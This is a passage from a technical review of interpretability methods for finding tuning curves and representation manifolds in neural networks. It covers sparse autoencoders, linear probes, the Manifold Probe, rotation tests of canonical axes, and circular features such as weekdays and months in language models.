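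SAE features take more work to obtain, because the analyst first has to train the SAE, often on billions of activations. The method also relies on the assumption that each concept adds one direction. But the SAE is trained without labels, so a bump-shaped curve for a variable that the training never used is informative. Gurnee and colleagues found such features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty affect which features appear and, when the concept is a continuous manifold, how many pieces the SAE divides it into.

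Probe directions are the easiest way to answer a specific question when the analyst already knows the variable and has labels for it, but they are tuned because the analyst trained them to be. For example, if an analyst trains seven probes, one per decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, to give 1 for works from their decade and 0 for the rest, their outputs on the training data will tile the years because training rewards that pattern. When there are fewer training inputs than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit even shuffled labels perfectly. Curves from held-out inputs are a fairer test of whether the activations carry the year, but, like any good probe score, they are not evidence that the network itself contains seven decade detectors.

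### Curve detectors in an image model

The best-known tuning curves in an artificial network belong to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It applies the same small filters at every position in an image and passes the results through a ReLU, so its activations have a privileged basis and, like neurons' firing rates, are never negative. In 2020, researchers measured ten units that respond to curved lines in a middle layer called mixed3b. A curve bulges towards one side, so its orientation repeats only after a full 360°, as head direction does.

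The researchers used images from the training set and also drew their own curves so that they could set the radius and orientation exactly. Each unit's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, the next began. Drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above a unit's average. For one unit, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a response by several standard deviations.

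Native units have the advantage that their tuning can be traced through the weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network computes its curve detectors, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. The hand-built detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a bump in a tuning plot, because a badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

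The ten units together spanned the circle, but some orientations had no dedicated detector. Odd "double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations, partly filled these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected superposition and trained SAEs on five of the network's early layers. For mixed3b, she used only the branch where curve detectors are concentrated and gave the dictionary eight times as many entries as there were dimensions. She trained on 5 billion activations, sampling positions in proportion to the size of their activation because most positions in an image are background with small activations.

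Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others peaked at orientations that no single unit preferred, filling several of the gaps. One double curve unit split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two orientations, and a leftover double detector. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the leftover's maximum activation fell and those of the two single detectors rose. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows how much the list of features depends on a setting the analyst picks.

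Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples rather than a systematic survey. It is also unclear what a gap-filling feature is. In the two-unit example, the direction U peaks at a value that neither unit prefers because it adds two overlapping curves. Directions that peak between neighbouring detectors exist wherever the curves overlap, so the existence of one in a gap would not mean much. It is more telling that the SAE learned such directions without orientation labels. Other experiments would be needed to determine whether the network uses them as separate detectors or the SAE has divided a continuous ring at convenient points.

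### How arbitrary are a language model's axes?

A ReLU privileges InceptionV1's units, but nothing similar privileges the coordinates of the residual stream, and many researchers have assumed that these coordinates are arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were versions of Mamba, which has a different architecture.

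Their test compares a model's axes with a target, such as the units of another model. For each target unit, it finds the model axis whose responses correlate best with that unit's on a training set of inputs, ignoring the sign of the correlation. It then correlates each matched pair on held-out inputs and averages the results over the target units to get a score. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the model's activations. If the axes were arbitrary, the score should stay the same.

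A random rotation lowered the alignment score between models. With Pythia-160M as the reference and 627 English sentences as inputs, the average alignment was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after rotation. Computed from unrounded scores, the drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and alignment fell in all 12 pairs. One pair consisted of two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points. Their alignment was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount, so the effect does not depend on a shared architecture.

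The second group of targets was voxels (small cubes of tissue) in the human brain's language network, measured in two experiments in which participants read the same sentences in a scanner. A random rotation lowered alignment by about 17% in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and by about 27% in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052). The third group was linguistic properties that people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

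| Target | Native minus rotated | Positive in |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
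| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

These effects are consistent but very small. A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7% of the variance and 0.25 about 6%, so most of the match remains after a random rotation. In the brain data, a correlation of 0.065 explains less than half a percent. Scanner noise is partly responsible for this low value, since a typical selected voxel's responses in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1. But most participants read each sentence three times, and averaging three readings would let a perfect predictor reach a correlation of roughly 0.5. The 17% and 27% seem large mainly because the starting values are so low. A voxel also pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so this part of the study doesn't test whether a unit in a language model resembles a neuron.

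De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that maximises alignment with each target. This rotation scored higher than the native axes for every model and target, reaching about 0.6 to 0.8 for the linguistic properties. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because those axes scored lower than the best rotation but higher than a random one.

The upper end of that scale is a demanding standard. For a single property, the best rotation points one axis along whatever direction predicts that property, so the axis is like a probe direction, tuned because the researchers optimised it. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic properties at once did just as well as separate ones, which is less surprising given that there were only 23 properties and every model had at least 768 axes. The gap below the optimum shows that most of the information about these properties does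 not lie along single axes, but it doesn't show that there is a truer set of axes that training failed to find.

Several checks make the lower comparison, native against random, fairly convincing. The difference was positive in all 32 combinations of four depths and eight targets, and significant in 28. Matching on signed rather than absolute correlations changed only one conclusion. The result for the second brain experiment became marginal, which the researchers attribute to a peculiarity of one GPT-2 model. They also excluded the first token of each sentence and some final tokens, because their activation vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and had inflated the results. Such tokens should also be excluded when averaging residual stream activations into tuning curves.

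The scoring rule favors wide networks. It lets many target units share one axis, and Khosla and Williams showed that such scores make a wide network look similar to almost anything. Their measure, soft matching, avoids this by giving every unit in each network an equal share of the matching. But this bias can't explain the effect of rotation, because rotating a model doesn't change its number of axes.

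The preference for native axes seems to be mostly learned. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gap between native and rotated alignment averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that treats coordinates individually because it scales each weight's update separately. Another is that a coordinate could inherit the tuning of a few neurons inside a layer, where an element-wise nonlinear function applies, if it receives most of its input from them.

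De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts for the linguistic properties and found that, in every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer units in the native axes than after rotation. They suggest that this concentration may limit interference between properties, but they did not test that.

### Stronger axes in vision and hearing

The method came from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which compared recordings from several brain systems with convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in this earlier work came much closer to the best possible rotation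 than those of language models do.

Brains contain neurons that respond selectively to faces, places and food, which all matter biologically. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop class-selective units, even though faces and food have no biological importance for them. This makes it hard to explain such axes by biological importance. The paper proposes instead that the axes help a system perform its task when its structure, including its nonlinear functions, already breaks the symmetry between rotations. Khosla and colleagues report several advantages that fit this idea, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas.

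It is an open question why language models should have weaker axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language forces one hidden state to carry grammar, meaning and much else at once, which favours mixing. But the comparison is confounded, because convolutional networks normally apply a nonlinear function to each unit, while the language study measured the residual stream, where there is none. Running the same rotation test on the neurons inside a transformer's layers would help separate the effect of language from the effect of which units were measured.

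## Fitting a manifold when the encoded variable is known

Rotating the axes changes every tuning curve but not the manifold's shape, so an analyst can fit the shape without first deciding which units to treat as neurons. Fitting is easiest when the analyst knows the variable's value on every input, as Modell knew the release date of every song. The simplest method averages the activations for each value and draws a curve through the averages. More elaborate methods address problems that averaging doesn't solve, mainly noise and the other information in the same activations.

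### Averages, principal components and a spline

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many inputs for each value of the variable, and record the activations at one layer and one token position.
2. Average the activations for each value. Each average is a centroid.
3. Run principal component analysis on the centroids and keep the leading components.
4. Join the centroids, in the order of the variable, with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces.

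Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used a version of this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations at layer 28. They ran the principal component analysis before averaging and kept 64 dimensions, then averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted cubic splines through the averages. Weekdays and months lay in order around loops, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages lay along open curves.

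The order of the steps matters. Principal component analysis of single activations finds the directions of greatest variance, so it can discard a variable with a small effect. Running it on the centroids instead finds only directions in which the averages differ, but seven weekdays give at most six components, and some may be noise.

Plotting more than two components is also worthwhile. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted the circles of weekdays and months that earlier researchers had found in the language model Mistral 7B. In three dimensions, both curves wove in and out of the plane in which they had looked like circles.

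### What averaging hides

Under the additive model of superposition, $x=\phi(z)+\eta(\xi)$, the average over all inputs with value $z$ is

$$\bar x(z)=\phi(z)+\mathbb E[\eta(\xi)\mid z].$$

The last term is the average contribution of everything else in those inputs. If it is the same for every $z$, it only shifts the whole curve, but if it changes with $z$, the fitted curve is the sum of the target's curve and an unrelated one.

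Suppose a model doesn't encode release dates, but represents songs at one point and books at another. If the share of songs in the dataset rises from 20% for 1950 to 80% for 2020, the yearly averages will move steadily from the book point towards the song point, in chronological order. Testing on held-out works won't reveal the problem, because they have the same imbalance. Shuffling the dates won't either, because it destroys the imbalance along with any real effect of time. As with tuning curves, the remedy is to compute the averages separately for songs and books, or to balance the dataset.

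Averaging also discards the spread of activations around each centroid. Neighbouring years can have distinct centroids while their activations overlap almost completely, which makes it hard to infer the year from a single activation. If a year's activations form two clusters, the centroid can lie between them, where no activations occur. One can test how serious this is by finding the point on the curve nearest each held-out activation and comparing that point's year with the true year.

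Noise in the centroids is easy to underestimate when the space has many dimensions. Llama 2-7b's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. If other content gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1, a centroid of 100 activations misses the true average by about $\sqrt{4096/100}=6.4$. Two values of the encoded variable with identical true averages will have centroids about 9 apart. Splitting the inputs into halves solves this problem, as it does in cross-validated PCA. The analyst computes the difference between the two values' centroids in each half, then takes the inner product of the two differences. This product averages zero when the true centroids coincide.

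A spline will pass smoothly through any set of points in any order, so a smooth curve alone is not evidence that the centroids vary smoothly with the variable. A better test is to leave out one value, fit the spline to the other centroids, and measure how far its prediction falls from the missing centroid, with that centroid computed on held-out inputs. Repeating this with the values in random order gives a baseline for the error. Shuffling labels across inputs instead tests whether the centroids differ at all.

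The order of the points can be good evidence if the analyst didn't impose it. Seven points can lie around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and the direction of travel, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the order of the week. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

### Why a high R² doesn't mean a straight line

A linear probe can predict a variable very well even from a strongly curved manifold. Many papers nonetheless cite the probe's $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that it predicts, as evidence that a model represents the variable "linearly".

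Suppose an angle $\theta$ is spread evenly from 0° to 180° and the activations are $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, which trace half a circle. The best linear probe for $\theta$ uses only the cosine and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.986. On three-quarters of a circle, the best linear probe still reaches 0.90.

Fitting in the opposite direction, from the variable to the activations, is more revealing. A straight line, $x\approx u\theta+c$, explains 83% of the variance on the half circle and 60% on three-quarters of a circle. With real data, this test should use the centroids, corrected for noise, because other content dominates the variance of single activations.

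The half circle is a mild case, because a curve can bend by any amount in directions that the probe ignores. Modell and colleagues describe a curve whose coordinates include $z$, $z^2$ and so on up to $z^p$. A probe for $z$ is exact, with an $R^2$ of 1, even though the curve winds through many dimensions. They suggest that networks bend their manifolds because each layer begins by applying linear operations to its input, so a curve with more bends makes more functions of the variable available to the next layer. This is a working hypothesis about what training favours, and the plots of curved manifolds don't test it.

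Probes have problems besides curvature. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations. They warn that probes can exploit spurious correlations and lack selectivity, which means they may do well on labels unrelated to what the model represents.

### One probe for each value

An analyst can train a family of probes, one for each of several values of the variable, instead of predicting the variable with one direction. The probes are usually the rows $w_i$ of a classifier's weight matrix. The classifier gives value $i$ the score $w_i^\top x+b_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

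Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied this to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They prompted it with a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and had it predict the next one. The model has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly give a distribution over numbers. After about 100 examples, this predicted distribution closely matched the one used to generate the list. Sarfati and colleagues treat the predicted distribution as the model's belief about the source of the numbers.

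As the source's mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve in the residual stream. Varying the standard deviation at a mean of 500 produced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to identify which of nine means, 50 apart, had produced an activation. Accuracy on held-out data rose from 0.87 at the earliest layer to 0.99 at the last.

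High accuracy shows only that flat boundaries can separate the nine groups. The training included no information that 350 lies between 300 and 400, but probes for nearby means still pointed in similar directions, and the similarity changed smoothly with the distance between the means. A weighted combination of the other probes also approximated the probe for an intermediate mean. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in a classifier for unordered categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

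Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 and applied it to other pairs. It worked only for nearby means, which they take as a sign of curvature. A straight line could produce the same failure if the probe's threshold stays fixed, because 400 and 450 lie on the same side of a boundary between 300 and 350. Refitting the threshold for each pair while keeping the direction would show which explanation is right.

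*belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), an independent reproduction, recovered most of these results, but its interpolated probes scored lower than originally reported. The original researchers' released code gave the same lower values. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that the number of dimensions the nine probes span rises through the layers and drops at the last one. In the reproduction, the drop disappeared when the same probes were fitted with a different optimisation algorithm, so it is at least partly a product of the fitting.

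### Feature fields

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, developed the theory behind probe families. An ordinary feature has one number as its value on each input. A feature field has a whole function as its value, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every possible mean. Their method, linear field probing, gives every point $\mu$ of the underlying space its own probe vector $\Psi(\mu)$ and reads the function as

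$$f(x,\mu)=x^\top\Psi(\mu).$$

They prove that the geometry of the probe vectors fully determines which functions the network can represent linearly. A circle shows why. If $\Psi(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, every activation gives

$$f(x,\theta)=x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta=A\cos(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which has a single peak at some direction $\theta_0$. No activation can represent the belief that the animal faces either north or south, since that function has two peaks. Adding $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$ to the probe vectors makes it possible. The ripples that bend a ring out of its plane thus also allow more complicated functions of direction.

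The curve of probe vectors differs from the manifold on which the activations lie. Sarfati and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a helicoid, a surface like a spiral ramp. If the groups follow one another along the ramp's axis, parallel boundaries can separate them, and all the probes lie along one direction even though the surface is curved. Reading out a variable is therefore a separate problem from describing how the network encodes it.

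### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe solves both problems together. It starts from the same additive model, $x=\phi(z)+\eta(\xi)$, and assumes that $z$ and $\xi$ are independent. Since adding a constant to $\phi$ and subtracting it from $\eta$ changes nothing, $\phi$ can have an average of zero. Any such curve that spans $d$ dimensions has the form

$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z),$$

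where each $u_k$ is a direction in activation space and each $f_k$ is a function of the variable. An ordinary probe fixes the function in advance, usually as $f(z)=z$, and looks for a direction that predicts it. The Manifold Probe looks for the functions as well. If $e_i$ is the difference between $f(z_i)$ and the probe's prediction, $w^\top x_i+b$, the method chooses $f$, $w$ and $b$ to minimise

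$$\sum_i e_i^2+\lambda_w\,w^\top w+\lambda_fJ(f).$$

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Without this condition, $f=0$ and $w=0$ would be a perfect but useless solution. After finding each function, the method searches for the next best one that is uncorrelated with those already found.

The two penalties prevent overfitting. The $\lambda_w$ term is the usual ridge penalty, which keeps the probe weights small. The other term penalises wiggly functions:

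$$J(f)=\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

For a wave of fixed height, doubling the number of cycles multiplies this penalty by sixteen. The method can therefore find a sharp feature only if the activations predict it well enough to outweigh the penalty.

Modell writes $f$ as a weighted sum of many known functions, $f(z)=\beta^\top h(z)$, which turns the search into matrix algebra. For time, these functions are cubic B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping bumps that cover the range. Let $X$ hold the activations and $H$ the values of the known functions, each with one row per input and the mean subtracted from every column. The smoothness penalty becomes $\beta^\top S\beta$ for a known matrix $S$.

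For any given $\beta$, the best weights $w$ come from ridge regression, and the loss that remains depends only on $\beta$:

$$\beta^\top M\beta,\qquad M=H^\top(I-A)H+\lambda_fS,\qquad A=X(X^\top X+\lambda_wI)^{-1}X^\top$$

The condition on the variance is $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta=1$ with $\Sigma=H^\top H/n$. Minimising one quadratic expression while holding another fixed is a generalised eigenvalue problem:

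$$M\beta=\nu\Sigma\beta$$

Each eigenvalue $\nu$ is the loss of its solution, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the best function, the next smallest gives the second best, and so on. Without penalties, this is canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding matching patterns in two sets of variables.

The second stage finds the directions $u_k$ by regressing the activations on each fitted function. The $u_k$ generally differ from the readout directions $w_k$. Suppose $z$ moves a two-dimensional activation along $(1,0)$, while an unrelated variable moves it along $(1,1)$. A readout of $z$ must be unaffected by the unrelated variable, so $w=(1,-1)$, but the direction that encodes $z$ is $u=(1,0)$. Plotting or steering with $w$ would therefore use the wrong geometry.

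In practice, each function needs its own penalty strengths. Modell alternates between fitting $w$ with $f$ fixed and fitting $f$ with $w$ fixed, and resets the penalties at every step with a standard statistical criterion. He proves that under mild conditions the alternation reaches the same solution as the eigenvalue problem.

The Manifold Probe is closely related to class averaging. If the variable takes a few separate values, each with its own indicator function in $h$, and the analyst keeps every function and removes the smoothness penalty, the fitted manifold consists of exactly the centred class averages. The method adds smoothing between values and ranks functions by how well the activations predict them. Like class averaging, it doesn't remove confounds. If the share of songs changes with the year, $z$ and $\xi$ are not independent, and the difference between songs and books enters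 the fitted curve.

Additivity can also fail. Sarfati and colleagues tested it on the model's beliefs about normal distributions by fitting one spline for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then adding the two displacements to predict the centroids for other combinations. The predictions missed the true surface, and in the independent reproduction the errors grew towards the corners of the grid. Treating the mean and standard deviation as separate concepts would therefore have been wrong here, but an analyst could still fit them as a single two-dimensional concept, as Modell does with latitude and longitude.

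### Time and place in Llama 2-7b

Modell took the dated works and US places from two datasets that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had collected for earlier work with linear probes. He used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. For time, he used splines with 280 knots, the points where a spline's polynomial pieces meet. For place, he multiplied splines in the two coordinates, with 40 and 80 knots.

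The most predictable function of time was very close to the year itself, so the ordinary probe had already found it. For place, the most predictable function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions were much more predictable than the rest. Predictability rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. In both datasets, the method also found many other functions that a probe for the raw variable would have missed, and these predicted held-out data better than chance.

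The separation into decades and states comes from rotating the functions after fitting them. The fit determines the functions only up to a rotation, so Modell used Varimax to look for a rotation that makes each function close to zero over most of its range. At layer 16, the five leading functions of time became localised bumps that roughly separated the decades, and many of the 32 leading functions of place concentrated on individual states.

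The bumps are weak evidence of tuned units in the model, because Varimax favours localised functions. Their locations are more informative. The training data contained coordinates but no state names or borders, so the match with states must come from the activations or from how the places are distributed. The separation of decades is rather loose. The five rotated functions had held-out $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44, which leaves more than half the variance of each unexplained. Five functions also can't provide a separate detector for each of seven decades.

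Modell then tested whether changing the activations along the manifold changes the model's answers. He chose 1,400 works from the test set, 200 per decade, and prompted the model to complete each one's release year. At the last token of the title, he added a multiple of a point on a fitted three-dimensional manifold:

$$x\leftarrow x+100\,\hat\phi(z)$$

He repeated this at each of the model's 32 layers for 70 target years, which makes 2,240 interventions per prompt. He measured each intervention's effectiveness by how much it raised the probability of a year within two years of the target.

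Completions shifted towards the target year. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. It also varied considerably with the target. The model usually still answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

This is evidence that the model uses these directions when it recalls a date, but weaker evidence that it uses the exact curve. The method estimates that $\hat\phi(z)$ is what the year normally contributes to an activation, so multiplying it by 100 pushes the activation far beyond any natural difference between years. The intervention also leaves the original date's contribution in place. A comparison with equally long vectors from a probe trained on shuffled dates would show how much of the effect depends on the manifold.

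### When similarity reflects distance

Once researchers have fitted a curve, they can check whether distances along it match distances in the variable, for example whether every decade takes up the same length of the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along their activation curves with distances along curves fitted to the model's output probabilities. The correlations were 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

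The two distances agree partly because the analyst joins both sets of centroids in the same order. Both distances therefore grow with the number of steps between two letters, however badly the centroids are placed.

Modell and colleagues avoid this by taking the order from the activations. They link each activation to its $K$ nearest neighbours, using the smallest $K$ that keeps the whole graph connected, and measure the distance between two activations as the length of the shortest path through the links. Isomap uses the same kind of graph but then flattens it, a step they omit.

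Their theory states when these path lengths should match distances in the concept. Scale the activations to length 1, and suppose that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance $d$ between them:

$$\cos\bigl(\phi(z),\phi(z')\bigr)=g(d^2),\qquad g'(0)<0$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is two minus twice the cosine similarity, so for a small step

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

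Every small step along the manifold is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for whole paths.

For the ring of Gaussian tuning curves with $\sigma=0.075$, the cosine similarity is 0.00003 between opposite directions and 0.007 between directions 120° apart, so noise would easily hide the difference. The path between opposite directions is still 50% longer than the path between directions 120° apart. The condition also applies only locally, so ringing at large separations doesn't violate it.

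Modell and colleagues tried this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that encoded the year. Position along the graph matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years lay further apart than earlier ones, so the spacing did not match. They then replaced the year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, using the year of GPT-2's release, and found a correlation of 0.99 between path length along the graph and distance on the new scale. On this scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 cover 4.7 times the distance of those from 1900 to 1909. The researchers chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so it needs to be tested on another model or period.

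They also examined text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages, from an OpenAI model. Path lengths for calendar dates correlated at 0.97 with distance around the year, while the match between colours and the colour wheel was weaker. Both results required projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components. The discarded components also contained clear structure, so the circle is only part of how the model represents dates.

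False links are the main danger. If one link wrongly joins 1910 to 1990, the path from 1900 to 1999 shrinks from 99 one-year steps to 20. Modell and colleagues report that analysts often have to remove such links by hand. An analyst who knows the expected order can remove links until the result matches it, so analysts should fix the rule for removing links in advance.

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Typical failure |
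|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, PCA and spline | Other content doesn't change with the variable | Enough inputs per value to make errors in the centroids smaller than their spacing | The curve follows a confound, or passes smoothly through noise |
| Single linear probe | Some projection rises steadily with the variable | More inputs than dimensions, or a ridge penalty | A high $R^2$ passes for a straight line; a closed loop gives a low one |
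| Probe family or linear field probe | Flat boundaries separate the values | Many inputs at each chosen value | Similarities and dimension depend on how the probes were trained |
| Manifold Probe | Contributions add up; the target is independent of other content and acts smoothly | Tens of thousands of inputs for the largest models, or PCA first | Confounds enter the curve; interacting variables break additivity |
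| Neighbour graph | Similarity falls with distance for nearby values | Dense sampling with little noise, usually in few dimensions | False links shorten paths |

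## Finding manifolds when the encoded variable is unknown

Every fitting method described so far needs the variable's value on each input. An analyst looking for unknown variables has no such labels, and usually starts from an SAE, which learns its dictionary from activations alone. An SAE can reconstruct a curved manifold accurately, but the analyst may still miss it because the SAE spreads the manifold over many features and doesn't show which ones belong together.

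*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), a post by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The post lists 23 SAE features that rebuild the curve. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", party names in legal opinions and descriptions of right triangles. Someone reading these labels one at a time would probably not guess that the features relate to rhyme.

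### Why an SAE cuts up a circle

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle in two dimensions. Whether the SAE had 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature fired only on its own arc. Adding features narrowed the arcs and slightly lowered the training loss.

A short calculation shows why narrower arcs pay. The SAEs minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, which cannot be negative. Spread $n$ directions of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest directions. If neighbouring directions are $\Delta=2\pi/n$ apart, the average sum of strengths is

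$$\frac{2\tan(\Delta/2)}{\Delta}.$$

This is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can't fall below 1, the length of the vector being rebuilt. A real encoder can't set the strengths this freely, but the incentive is the same.

Every feature has a preferred angle, even though no point on this circle is special. These preferences come entirely from the penalty and the requirement that feature strengths not be negative. So bump-shaped tuning in an SAE is not enough to show that the network itself divides the variable into pieces.

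### Clustering features into circles

If an SAE covers a manifold with many overlapping features, neighbouring features should point in similar directions, so clustering the dictionary should group them together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used this idea to search for manifolds.

They first had to decide which clusters count as a single multidimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture, however its axes are rotated. A feature is separable if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, and a mixture if its parts never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A circle is irreducible because its sine and cosine constrain each other, so it isn't separable, and no straight line passes near most of its points, so it isn't a mixture.

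Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely they fit in two dimensions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between the two axes over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around some line. Despite its name, a high separability index means the axes are hard to separate, so a good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

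The search has three steps:

1. Cluster the dictionary directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations from one cluster's features alone, skipping inputs on which none of them fires.
3. Project the result onto pairs of principal components and compute the two indices.

In GPT-2 small, the search produced 1,000 clusters. Three of them contained circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in the right order. When the researchers combined the two indices into one score, the weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th, but another way of combining them put the months 105th. Engels and colleagues had already spotted the circles by eye, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than a blind discovery. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

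The researchers plotted whichever components showed each circle best. Choosing among four planes raises the chance of finding seven random points in weekday order from 1 in 360 to at most about 1 in 90. The chance of finding twelve random points in month order remains negligible.

They then tested whether models calculate with the circles, using questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 weekday questions right, where guessing would give 7, so a model can have a well-ordered circle without being able to do arithmetic on it.

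For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the weekday's token, within the top five principal components. They replaced the point for the prompt's day with the point for another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day. This is good evidence that the models use position on the circle to represent the day when they calculate the answer.

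The SAE plane found by clustering worked nearly as well as the one fitted with labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening with the fitted circle left the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) 2.58 above the original answer's, compared with 2.01 for the SAE plane. When the researchers applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the fitted one had no useful effect, while the SAE plane still put the new answer 2.32 ahead. The labelled fit may have picked up details specific to one layer.

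The second step of the search could produce a false discovery, because two unrelated features that both fire rarely will look mutually exclusive once the analyst drops every input on which neither fires. The mixture index should catch this case. A more general safeguard is to project the original activations, instead of the SAE's reconstruction, onto the plane, since a shape that appears only in the reconstruction probably comes from the SAE. Engels and colleagues did this for the weekdays in Mistral, and the circle was still there.

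The method found few interpretable shapes. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are present but the clustering misses them. Clustering by direction can miss a manifold because the features that share it need not point in similar directions. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, while two perpendicular directions that span the plane of the same circle have a similarity of zero.

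### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish a global and a local way for an SAE to represent a manifold. In the global way, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features $S$ rebuilds every point $x$ on the manifold to within some error $\varepsilon$:

$$\left\|x-\sum_{i\in S}a_i(x)\,v_i\right\|\le\varepsilon$$

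A compact group of features has at most as many members as the manifold has linear dimensions, so the features serve as coordinate axes. Features can also represent a manifold locally, with each covering only a region of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and divide it into two cases. A manifold is shattered if different regions use almost entirely separate features. It is diluted if the features overlap heavily but no compact group is enough to represent the manifold.

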